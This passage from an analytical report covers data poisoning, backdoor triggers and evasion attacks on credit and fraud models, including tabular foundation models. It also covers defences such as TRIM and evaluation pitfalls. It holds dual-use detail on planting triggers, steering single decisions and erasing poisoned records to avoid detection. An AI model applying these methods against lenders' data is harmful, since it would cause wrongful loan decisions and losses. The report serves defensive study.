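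Across the experiments, poisoning raised the model's error to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model, but it had less effect on the loan data. Linear regression fitted those data poorly even before the attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when genuine records are already scattered widely around the model's line, false records cannot shift the line as far.

The attacker did not need the lender's own data. False loans built from a substitute sample produced errors between 1% lower and 11% higher than those built from the real training set. A much cruder attack, which takes a fraction of a second, also worked. It draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the real data, pushes every value to the end of its range and picks the outcome that is least likely under the model. For LASSO on the loan data, it beat the optimised attack by 11%.

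Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, applied the two-level problem to logistic regression, which many lenders use. They fixed the labels of the false records in advance, half in each class, and let the attacker choose only the other entries. None of their eight datasets concerns credit, and the results varied widely. With 5% false records, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on spam filtering, 13 on counterfeit banknotes and 1.4 on breast cancer diagnosis. With 20%, it fell by 29 points on banknotes and 10 on cancer. They allowed combinations of values that could not occur in reality, which helps the attacker, but their search did not guarantee the best attack, so a stronger one may exist.

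Simply relabelling records does less damage, and how much depends on the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests on images of handwritten digits, relabelling 20% of the training set lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for logistic regression and by less than 1 point for a random forest.

### TRIM

A false record usually fits the true pattern badly. Jagielski and colleagues built a defence called TRIM on this. If the lender has *N* records and believes that *p* of them are false, TRIM works as follows:

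1. Train the model on *N* − *p* records picked at random.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction is from the recorded outcome for all *N* records.
3. Keep the *N* − *p* records with the smallest errors and retrain on those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

TRIM may keep a few false records, but only ones close enough to the genuine pattern to do little harm. In tests of two regression methods on all three datasets, it brought the error below the clean model's or within 1% of it. Older methods for handling outliers sometimes made the poisoned models worse, because they look for unusual records and the false records resembled the real data.

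To use TRIM, the lender has to specify how many records are false, which it would rarely know. If its guess is too low, false records stay in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine loans, starting with those the model predicts least accurately. The results also depend on the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested seven regression methods and found that some still lost a good deal of accuracy after TRIM cleaned the data. A variant called iTrim did better in almost all cases.

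### Changing one decision

The number of false records needed to change one applicant's decision depends heavily on the model. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only change labels and wants a particular applicant approved. They looked for the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and also give the wanted decision. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they calculated lower and upper bounds.

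The upper limit comes from adding enough copies of the applicant's record, all with the wanted label, to outnumber the real data, then training a classifier and counting how many original labels it contradicts. The lower limit comes from splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the answers.

On a public loan dataset with 11,200 training records, the upper limit on the number of label changes needed to change one decision averaged 3,548, or almost 32% of the labels, the highest share of the 15 datasets tested. The lower limit averaged 111. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels counted in the upper limit and trained new classifiers, they got the wanted decision 93% of the time. On a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels could cause one image of a 0 to be classified as a 4.

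The loan figure probably overstates what an attacker would need. The definition requires the classifier to agree with every label, so the figure also counts genuine labels that no linear model could fit. If the best linear model gets 12% of past loans wrong, the figure can't fall below 12%, even for an applicant right next to the cut-off.

Models that rely on similar past cases are far easier to steer. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. These models read a table of labelled records, called the context, each time they make a prediction, instead of training on the lender's data. The attacker replaces one to five of these records with exact copies of the target record, each with the wrong label.

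Across 30 datasets, with up to 2,400 records in the context, a single falsely labelled copy changed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies changed almost all of them. Copies with the true label changed almost none, so the false label was responsible. The models still ranked the other records almost as well as before. TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote of the records in the context, and the falsely labelled copy also increased the weight of genuine records that had the same label as the copy.

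Alparslan then trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned tables. The random forest almost always changed its decision, CatBoost did so about as often as the foundation models, and logistic regression hardly ever did. The forest was probably vulnerable because each tree usually trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given record. In trees trained on the false copy, the chosen applicant follows the same path as the copy and gets its label, which is enough to win a majority vote.

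One of the 30 datasets covers card fraud, but it supplied only 30 of the 1,480 chosen records, and five of those were in the rare class. It therefore provides little evidence about getting a fraudulent payment through. A bank can also easily find exact copies if it checks for duplicates of a record before scoring it. Alparslan chose exact copies to show the weakness, not to evade such a check.

### Changing decisions for a group

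An attacker may not know who will apply next month but may still want a certain kind of applicant to get the wrong decision. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measure such an attack by its target damage, which is the increase in the error rate within the targeted group, and its collateral damage, which is the increase among everyone else. The attack becomes a chosen-record attack if the group is one person, and an attack on general accuracy if the group is the whole population.

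They defined groups either by matching education, race and gender or by letting a clustering algorithm find similar records. The attacker takes records of people in the group from a separate dataset, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training data. The researchers tested this on UCI Adult, a set of 48,843 census records, with a small neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table shows the average target damage for the five groups that suffered most:

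| False records per genuine group member | Matched groups | Clustered groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.3 points | 19.1 points |
| 1 | 21.0 points | 34.3 points |
| 2 | 19.5 points | 36.7 points |

In the worst case, the error rate in one cluster rose by 66.7 points. With one false record per group member, collateral damage averaged 1.4 points for the five worst clusters. These clusters are the most vulnerable groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms on the same census data that groups differ widely in how easily an attacker can affect them. Other work, such as *Adversarial Bias* (2025), uses poisoning to widen the gaps between demographic groups.

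Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some models can't avoid this weakness. If a model decides separately for each of *k* groups, then for any set of *n* records there is an attack using at most *n*/*k* false records that will more likely than not change the trained model. The simple lender at the start of this discussion is such a model. False records only have to outweigh the genuine ones in the smallest group, so more data on people in other groups doesn't help.

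TRIM gave uneven protection here. On photographs of faces, with two false records per genuine one, it cut the damage from 48 points to zero in one group, from 31 to 6 in another, and from 29 to 19 in a third. In a fourth group, the damage rose from 24 to 26. When false records are consistent with each other and make up most of a small region of the data, the model learns to fit them, so its errors on them no longer stand out.

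### Planting a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally except on records that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. The attacker puts the trigger into some training records that have the label they want, and the model learns to associate the two. In lending, the trigger could be a request for exactly $7,350 over 60 months to pay for a house move. Anyone who knew this combination could then use it to get a loan.

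The Tabdoor study by Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested three neural networks for tabular data on several datasets, including one of 589,000 loans. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One sets a single feature above its highest genuine value by 10% of the feature's range, which is easy for the model to learn but also easy for staff to notice. The other sets three important features to their most common values, so that each looks ordinary by itself, but in a combination that no genuine record has.

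In most tests, adding at most 3% false records to the data raised the attack success rate to close to 100% and barely changed accuracy on normal records. The attacks also worked on XGBoost, the gradient-boosting method. The inconspicuous trigger was less reliable on DeepFM, another type of network, with the loan data. It succeeded on 81% to 99% of records in five runs with 3% false records.

The attacker can leave every label correct by adding the trigger only to records that already have the wanted label. On the loan data, this took about twice as many records. *CatBack* (2025) describes a newer backdoor method for tabular data that outperformed Tabdoor, particularly on complex datasets.

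These success rates should be compared with how often the trigger works on a clean model. On a physics dataset, Pleiter and colleagues noticed that the inconspicuous trigger already made the clean model predict the attacker's chosen class in most cases, so the attacker could have altered the record at test time without poisoning the training data. For the attack to work on a credit model, an applicant must also be able to enter the trigger values on the form, but the researchers chose the trigger features for their importance to the model.

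Tabular foundation models can learn a trigger from very few records. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) put ten triggered records into a context of 2,000 records of computer network traffic. TabPFN then accepted 95.9% of hostile traffic that carried the trigger, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. The trigger was crude, with values ten standard deviations above the mean. Relabelling 5% of the records, with no trigger added, left both models at least 99% accurate. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records entered the context did no consistent damage, even with control of 20% of it.

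### What the attacker needs and what the lender sees

| Goal | False records used in the experiments | Control over labels | Control over the later application | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General failure | 4% to 20% of the data | Usually needed | None | Falls, often sharply |
| One chosen record | One to five copies for forests and foundation models; far more for linear models | Needed | None, but the attacker must know its contents | Almost unchanged |
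| A group | Half to twice the number of genuine members | Needed | None | Falls mainly within the group |
| A trigger | Up to 3% in most tests | Optional | Needed | Almost unchanged |

Of these attacks, a lender is likely to notice only the one on general accuracy in its usual tests. The simple model originally rejected all 40 people in Cal's group and was wrong about the 16 who repaid. After the attack, it approves all 40 and is wrong about the 24 who defaulted. The eight extra errors in 10,000 loans lower its accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

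The lender may not see even that much, because its test data normally come from the same source as its training data. If the test set also contains false records, the model's answers on them count as correct. In Cal's group, the error rate on genuine loans rises from 40% to 60%, but it appears to be 49% if the nine false ones are included. A backdoor is even harder to spot, because the test data either lack the trigger or pair it with the label the attacker chose.

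### Getting false records into a lender's data

In all these experiments, the attacker can write records or labels directly into the data. A loan applicant can't do that, because a record normally gets a label only if the lender grants the loan and waits months to see whether the borrower repays.

This makes some poisoning attacks much harder than others. To teach the model that people like Dee are safe, an attacker needs repaid loans to such people, but the lender rejects their applications. The lender also rejects people like Cal, so the 40 past loans in his group must date from when the cut-off was more lenient, or from cases where staff overruled the model. An attacker could take out loans just inside the cut-off and repay them, hoping each rebuild of the model would move the boundary a little further, but this would be slow.

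The opposite attack, making the lender reject people like Ana, is easier. The attacker can borrow with a credit file like hers, keep the money and default. Each default loses the lender money and adds a misleading example to its model's training data.

Scale is another obstacle. If a lender trains on 400,000 loans, a backdoor that needs 3% of the data requires about 12,000 of them. At $10,000 each, the attacker would have to borrow $120 million. The backdoor with true labels fits how lenders collect data, since the borrowers could be good customers who repay on time but fill in the form in an unusual way, though the attacker would still need thousands of them.

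Delay also hinders the attacker. If the lender waits 12 months to label a loan and rebuilds its model once a year, a false record takes between one and two years to affect a decision. False records can affect fraud models sooner, because a bank can label a card payment as soon as the customer disputes it. A cardholder who disputes genuine purchases, for whatever reason, adds false fraud labels to the bank's data.

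Some lenders estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called "reject inference". Anyone can then add records to the training data by applying and being turned down. But the lender chooses the label, so the attacker has less control than in most of the experiments.

Someone with direct access to the data avoids nearly all of these obstacles. Pleiter and colleagues consider two such cases, one in which a lender hands training to an outside firm and one in which an attacker partly controls a data source. A lender that buys loan histories from another company receives the facts and the outcomes together, without waiting. An employee who can edit repayment records could reverse the labels that show whether selected past borrowers defaulted, so that the model approves risky loans or refuses good customers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI risks in finance,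 describes this attack. Gupta and colleagues point out that labels from external sources often contain errors, so a few false ones could pass for ordinary mistakes.

With a foundation model, the attacker also doesn't have to wait for retraining. If a bank connects the model directly to a live table, a false record affects predictions starting with the next one. Alparslan notes that the attacker can then delete the record, so an investigator who checks the table later would find nothing wrong unless the bank had logged the records behind each decision.

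## What do the two kinds of attack do to a lender's errors and losses?

Suppose each repaid loan earns the example lender 1 and each default loses it 5, the same ratio as in the German credit cost table. Without an attack, it lends to Ana and Ben and makes 2. With the budget of 0.1 used before, the attacks have these results:

| Attack | Approved afterwards | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
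| None | Ana, Ben | 100% | 2 |
| Untargeted | Ana, Cal | 50% | −4 |
| Approval-directed | Ana, Ben, Cal | 75% | −3 |
| Rejection-directed | Ana | 75% | 1 |

The lender is equally accurate under either targeted attack, but one halves its profit and the other turns that profit into a loss. The untargeted attack costs the lender the most because it causes both errors, though five-sixths of that cost comes from Cal's loan.

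Which attack does more harm depends on how serious the decision-maker considers each kind of error. A benefits office might consider a wrongful refusal worse than an overpayment, in which case an attack aimed at rejections would do more harm than one aimed at approvals.

### Counting the errors on real loans

The Lending Club study by Niewzwaag and colleagues gives enough detail to count both kinds of error. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers and a transformer for tabular data. Because defaulters are a minority, the training gave extra weight to errors on them, which makes the models more likely to predict default. In each test set of about 62,600 loans, the logistic regression flags about 17,500 borrowers, although only about 12,300 default.

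The researchers altered the test records in four ways. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool moved defaulters towards the "fully paid" class, so all three were approval-directed. The fourth method, salt-and-pepper noise, sets randomly chosen values to the minimum or maximum of their range. It has no target class and can move any borrower in either direction.

Only six facts could change: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and zip code. The directed attacks changed only the first four, while the noise could also change the loan purpose or zip code.

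FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range would be about $870,000. But the researchers removed implausible values before scaling, and the paper doesn't give the limits they used, so it is unclear how much the budget allows an applicant to misstate their income.

The counts below are calculated from the published recall and the number of borrowers flagged by the normally trained logistic regression. Profits are calculated at the example's prices, as if all loans were the same size. The baseline differs slightly from the figures in the first section because the study averaged these results over a different set of runs.

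| Test records | AUC | Accuracy | False approvals | False rejections | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 82.3% | 2,980 | 8,120 | 27,300 |
| FGSM or PGD | 0.862 | 80.1% | 4,310 | 8,110 | 20,600 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 78.4% | 5,400 | 8,120 | 15,200 |
| Random noise | 0.861 | 79.3% | 3,240 | 9,740 | 24,300 |

FGSM adds about 1,330 false approvals and no false rejections. Noise adds about 260 false approvals and 1,620 false rejections. Noise therefore lowers accuracy more, but FGSM costs the lender more than twice as much.

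AUC is also misleading here, because it is higher under DeepFool than under FGSM even though DeepFool does nearly twice as much financial damage. DeepFool moves a defaulter only just past the cut-off, which changes the decision but barely changes the ranking. FGSM moves every defaulter by the full budget. Those who still aren't approved cost the lender nothing, but their new scores disturb the ranking. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, however, because DeepFool has no fixed budget.

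Noise is the closest thing in the study to an untargeted attack, but nobody optimised it to cause errors, so its low cost to the lender is not evidence that untargeted attacks are mild. An untargeted FGSM attack with the same budget would cause the same false approvals as the directed version and could also make the model reject good borrowers. It would cost the lender at least as much, as it does in the four-applicant example.

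The other two models also lose accuracy only on defaulters. Under all three directed attacks, the neural network still approves 82.5% of good borrowers and the transformer 84.0%, the same as before. DeepFool lowers the share of defaulters caught from 75.9% to 50.5% for the transformer, but only from 77.3% to 75.1% for the neural network.

### Fraud, where accuracy hardly moves

Accuracy is even less informative in fraud detection, because fraud is rare. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression and applied FGSM to the frauds it had caught, aiming to make them pass as legitimate.

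The attack cut the share of frauds caught from 92% to 56%, while accuracy stayed at 99%. The test set, a fifth of the data, contains about 98 frauds among some 57,000 payments. The attack therefore let through roughly 35 more frauds, which changes accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points.

The attack was unrealistic because it changed all 30 inputs by 2.2 each, including 28 anonymised combinations of facts that no fraudster could set directly.

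Fok and colleagues also found that larger budgets did no further damage. This is odd for a logistic regression, since a longer step in the right direction should always lower the fraud score further. The rounding problem described earlier may be the cause. If so, a version of the attack aimed at the "legitimate" label might have got more frauds through.

### The suspicious zip code

The zip code is the most likely reason for the Lending Club models' unusually high AUC on unaltered records. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used what appears to be the same Lending Club file, with about 396,000 loans. They removed five columns, including the address that contains the zip code, and their gradient-boosting model reached an AUC of only 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Simonetto and colleagues obtained. Niewzwaag and colleagues also dropped three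 of the other four columns, so those three can't explain the difference.

The addresses in the file look invented. The notebook *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024) uses a file with the same number of rows and rates of missing data, and it prints a few of the addresses. One is in "Mendozaberg", Oklahoma, and the same zip code appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia. The data dictionary describes only the first three digits of a zip code, but these addresses have all five. Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, which uses a similar Lending Club subset, tells students that the subset is a special version and that the original file won't work.

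If an artificial zip code carries much of the information about default, the directed attacks may have been unable to get many defaulters misclassified because they couldn't change it. This may also explain why the noise, which could change the zip code, did so much damage.

The researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, and the results fit this explanation. There the noise could change the borrower's state but no zip code, and it lowered the logistic regression's AUC only from 0.702 to 0.700, compared with a drop from 0.904 to 0.861 on the Lending Club data. The Lending Club error counts therefore show how the attacks differ in kind, but they are a poor guide to how many bad loans a real lender would make.

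### When a model scores better under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested adversarial training. They trained five more versions of each model on data in which 20% of the records were altered, using each of the four methods in turn and then a mixture. They tested every version on unaltered records and on each kind of altered record. For logistic regression, the shares of defaulters caught were:

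| Training data | Unaltered test | FGSM or PGD test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| With FGSM | 71.0% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| With PGD | 74.5% | 89.9% | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| With DeepFool | 76.5% | 81.3% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| With noise | 75.3% | 65.0% | 59.9% | 72.9% |
| With a mixture | 74.6% | 83.4% | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The model trained with FGSM catches far more defaulters when their records have been altered to hide them than when the records are unaltered. Its AUC on attacked records is 0.947, higher than the original model's 0.904 on unaltered ones.

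This happened because the researchers altered only defaulters. If two applicants have identical records but only one will repay, no model can tell them apart. Suppose the defaulter's stated income is then raised by 0.1 while the other record stays the same. A model trained on many such pairs would learn that the higher income signals default and would rank every pair correctly. It would also wrongly penalise a good borrower who had exaggerated by the same amount or who actually earned more.

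The researchers partly acknowledge this, explaining that FGSM and PGD shift defaulters' records by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise. They regard the improvement from DeepFool training as genuine because DeepFool's changes are small and vary from record to record. But the logistic regression trained with DeepFool also catches 81.3% of defaulters after an FGSM attack, up from 76.5% before it.

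The test has a second problem. When an attacker uses a logistic regression's weights to seek approval, every change lowers *z* or leaves it the same. Such an attack can't increase the share of defaulters caught, yet it appears to do so for four of the five retrained versions. The altered test records must have come from an attack on a different model, probably the original one. An attacker who knew the retrained model would reverse any change that raised *z* after retraining.

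Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a related problem in image classification ten years earlier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained a classifier on FGSM-altered photographs and found that it was more accurate on altered photographs than on normal ones. FGSM had used the true label to choose each change, so the classifier could infer the label from the change. They called this "label leaking" and recommended that FGSM use the model's predicted label instead. The effect also disappeared when they used an attack with many steps, because its changes were less predictable.

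PGD's extra steps don't solve the problem in the lending study, where the PGD-trained logistic regression has an AUC of 0.948 on attacked records. In that study an altered record means a future default, and PGD altered the same people's records as FGSM. Using the model's predictions to choose which records to alter would solve the problem. The tester would then alter the records of everyone the model rejects, including the about 8,100 good borrowers whom the original model rejects, so an altered record would no longer mean a future default. A stricter test would shift every applicant towards approval, since people fill in the form before they know the decision. In either case, the tester should also recalculate the attack for each retrained model.

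Including good borrowers would also give a better estimate of the lender's losses. FGSM got about 14% of the defaulters flagged by the original model approved. If it also got 14% of the wrongly rejected borrowers approved, the lender would gain about 1,150 good loans, and its loss from the attack would be about 5,500 instead of 6,650.

The leak reappears in the Prosper data. The neural network's AUC there was 0.698 without an attack and 0.588 under FGSM, but after training with FGSM it was 0.811 on attacked records. The researchers take the replication as support for adversarial training, but it has the same flaw because it uses the same design. The other two models gained much less, with AUCs of 0.701 for logistic regression and 0.712 for the transformer on the matching FGSM tests.

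They recommend training with a mixture of attacks, since it gave the most balanced results across the tests. This may be good advice, but the published figures can't confirm that, because the mixture includes the attacks that leak the label. The results do show that training against directed attacks gave no protection against noise. On noisy records, the logistic regression's AUC was 0.855 after FGSM training and 0.861 without it.

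The researchers also report that the more complex models lost little or no performance on honest applicants. After FGSM training, the transformer's accuracy on unaltered records rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Together, these changes mean about 920 more false approvals and 2,300 fewer false rejections. At the example's prices, profit falls by about 8%. The lender could probably recover most of the lost profit by adjusting its cut-off, because the AUC barely changed.

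### Forecast losses are not real losses

Lenders also use default probabilities to set interest rates and decide how much money to hold against losses, so an attack can do harm without changing which loans are approved. Baviskar studied this using a small neural network and a credit-default dataset that the paper doesn't name. The paper's example of an attacker is a customer gaming a scorecard, but the attacks are untargeted, so they also push good borrowers towards rejection.

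| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 |

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of default do default. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across bands of similar predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. PGD raised both measures, and lower values are better.

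The last three rows give monetary losses in arbitrary units. Expected loss is each borrower's probability of default times the amount owed times the share the lender would fail to recover, summed over all borrowers. A $10,000 loan with a 45% chance of default and a 60% loss if the borrower defaults adds $2,700. Value at risk is the level that total losses should exceed only 5% of the time, and expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 5% of cases. PGD raised expected loss by 5%, value at risk by 2% and expected shortfall by 0.7%.

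It would be easy to read the first figure as 5% more money lost, but the attack changes neither the borrowers nor what they owe. The increase most likely comes from the model's own probabilities, which makes it a change in the forecast. The four applicants show how far a forecast can diverge from reality. The table assumes a loss of 5 per default, adds up the forecast over all four applicants and lets each attack use its full budget even where the decision doesn't change:

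| Attack | Forecast loss | Actual loss from defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 11.5 | 5 |
| Approval-directed | 10.3 | 5 |
| Rejection-directed | 12.4 | 0 |

The approval-directed attack makes Cal and Dee look safer, so it lowers the forecast while causing a real loss. The rejection-directed attack raises the forecast although nobody defaults. An untargeted attack raises some default probabilities and lowers others, but it raises more than it lowers where most people repay. This fits Baviskar's finding that the model predicted more defaults than occurred among the borrowers rated riskiest under attack. A lender that used expected loss to detect applicants gaming its model could see expected loss fall as the attack succeeded.

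Baviskar also reports that the cut-off with the lowest cost rises under attack. The paper's formula for the ideal cut-off appears to be inverted, since at a five-to-one cost ratio it gives five-sixths instead of one-sixth. The reported result comes from costs measured at a range of cut-offs, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

Baviskar's adversarial training recalculated the attacks at every training step. The retrained model's AUC was 0.743 on unaltered records and fell to 0.666 under PGD, as it should under a working attack. Training recovered only about a tenth of the AUC that PGD had removed, but it cut the calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03. These modest gains are more believable than the Lending Club model's rise above its clean score, though the two studies used different data and budgets.

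### What to measure for each goal

No single figure works for every attacker. A useful evaluation starts with the attacker's goal, which determines both whose records to alter and which errors to count:

| Attacker's goal | Records to alter | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | Everyone the model classifies correctly | False approvals and false rejections, counted separately |
| Approvals | Everyone the model rejects, including good borrowers | Default recall, and how many of the newly approved would repay |
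| Rejections | Everyone the model approves | Share of good borrowers still approved, and the profit lost |
| One chosen record | That record only | Whether the decision changes, and the smallest and cheapest change that would do it |

For the first three goals, the tester should also report profit before and after the attack, using the lender's own cut-off and the size of each loan. A hundred false approvals on small loans may cost less than one on a large loan. AUC is useful for comparing models before the lender has chosen a cut-off, but the DeepFool results show that it can rank attacks in the wrong order. Calibration matters most where the probability determines the interest rate, because an applicant can then gain from a lower score even if the decision stays the same.

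As Dee's case showed, a tester can learn little about a chosen record from an average. The tester can instead report how many applicants could change the lender's decision with a small alteration, how many would need a large one, and how many couldn't change it at all.

Attacks meant to cause rejections are the hardest to measure once a model is in use, because the lender doesn't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A tester can instead alter the records of past loans that borrowers repaid and count how many the model now rejects.

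## Can an attack be aimed at a group, and who is harmed?

An attacker can shift loans from one group of applicants to another without changing how many mistakes the lender makes. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. Before the attack, the model makes five false rejections and five false approvals in each group. After the attack, all ten errors in A are false approvals and all ten in B are false rejections.

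| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 55 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, rejected | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Would default, rejected | 35 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The attack is approval-directed in A and rejection-directed in B. Across both groups, the lender still approves 120 people and makes ten errors of each kind. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, the lender's profit is 60 before and after the attack. None of its usual figures change, but five more creditworthy people in B are refused loans.

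### Two measures of fairness

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Equalised odds requires the same error rates among people with the same outcome:

P(reject | would repay, A) = P(reject | would repay, B)

P(approve | would default, A) = P(approve | would default, B)

Researchers measure unfairness by how far a model is from meeting these conditions. In the example, the attack widens the gap in approval rates from 0 to 20 percentage points. The false rejection rate was 8.3% in both groups before the attack, and it falls to 0% in A and rises to 16.7% in B. The false approval rate was 12.5% in both, and it rises to 25% in A and falls to 0% in B. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in these two rates, so it grows from 0 to 25 points.

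Some regulators use a ratio of approval rates instead of a difference. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. After the attack, B's rate is 71% of A's.

The two measures can give different results. If only 40 people in B would repay, a model that made no errors would satisfy equalised odds but have a 20-point gap in approval rates. The lender can calculate approval rates as soon as it has made its decisions, but to check equalised odds it would also need to know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and that data is missing. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Kallus and Zhou showing that a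 model can satisfy a fairness condition on the loans a lender granted and still be unfair to applicants as a whole.

Accuracy limits how large a hidden gap can be. If two groups of 100 have the same share of creditworthy people, each error changes the gap in approval rates by at most one point. A model that makes 20 errors can't have a gap above 20 points, so the attack in the example produces the largest gap possible at 90% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the limit would be 10 points.

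Small groups have much less protection. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, a model could reject everybody in B, 60 of them wrongly, make no other mistakes and still be 94% accurate.

### Poisoning aimed at the gap

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest two motives for such an attack. Someone might want a government agency's model to look unfair to discredit it, or might profit from biased loan decisions. The paper gives no example of either. Solans and colleagues add that people who label data carelessly can cause the same harm unintentionally.

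The attacks use the two-level method described earlier, with a new objective for the attacker. Solans and colleagues choose the records that maximise

Σ ℓ(*x*, approve) over the disadvantaged group + (*p*/*m*) · Σ ℓ(*x*, reject) over the advantaged group

Here ℓ is the trained model's loss on a person's record *x* with the label shown, *p* is the number of disadvantaged people and *m* is the number of advantaged people. The ratio *p*/*m* gives the groups equal weight. The loss on "approve" is high when the model strongly predicts rejection, so the attacker does best when the model rejects disadvantaged people and approves advantaged ones. The formula does not include whether people would repay, and it does not reward the attacker for keeping accuracy high.

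The attacker starts from genuine records with reversed labels and follows the gradient, keeping every value within the range found in the training data. Solans and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records for 6,167 people, used to predict reoffending. They did not test it on loan data. The attack widened the gaps between groups in every setting and had a moderate effect on accuracy. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less.

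An attacker with similar data but no access to the model or its training set could also widen the gaps. But once false records made up more than about 20% of the data, this attack's effects became erratic, and it sometimes reduced accuracy enough for staff to notice easily. False records designed for logistic regression had less effect on decision trees and random forests, so banks that use tree ensembles may be less vulnerable to them.

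On the artificial data, the model's rate of wrongly refusing creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group fell. The gap still widened because false approvals in the advantaged group rose by more. A lender can therefore become less fair by these measures while bearing most of the direct cost itself.

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two other attacks. Their influence attack maximises

ℓ_accuracy + λ · (1/*N*) Σ (*g* − *ḡ*) · *d*(*x*)

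The first term is the model's ordinary loss. In the second, *g* is 1 for a member of the advantaged group and 0 for anyone else, *ḡ* is its average, *N* is the number of people, and *d*(*x*) is a person's distance from the cut-off, positive on the approval side. The sum grows as group membership better predicts the decision. When λ is 0, the attack is on accuracy alone, and a larger λ puts more weight on unfairness.

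The attacker makes many copies of two records, one for an advantaged person with the favourable label and one for a disadvantaged person with the unfavourable label, then adjusts the copies by following the gradient. After each step, the attacker moves the copies to the nearest values that a filter for unusual records would accept.

The anchoring attack needs no gradient. The attacker picks an advantaged person with a bad outcome and adds copies of that record to the training data with a good outcome. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a good outcome and adds copies with a bad one. The model then learns to treat people like the first more favourably and people like the second less favourably. The attacker can pick the two people at random or choose those with the largest number of similar records.

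Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on COMPAS, survey data on drug use and the German credit data, with gender as the group. They added false records equal to between 10% and 100% of the number of genuine ones. The influence attack widened the gaps most. Replications only partly support this. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* couldn't reproduce the results from the paper alone and struggled even with its code, but their partial reimplementation supported three of its five main claims. In a replication with the same title, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues found that both attacks affect fairness.

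### How much accuracy does a large gap cost?

*Adversarial Bias* re-tested the anchoring attack on German credit data and compared it with a stronger one, the Proportional Fairness Attack. In the new attack, the attacker aims for the most unfair model possible, which approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds people whose predicted decision doesn't match this pattern, and adds copies of their records with labels that do. Repeating this pushes the model further towards deciding by group alone.

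The table shows the change from a clean model, in percentage points, when the attacker adds as many false records as there are genuine ones. For the anchoring attack, the attacker picked people at random, built 100 poisoned datasets and used the one that reduced fairness the most.

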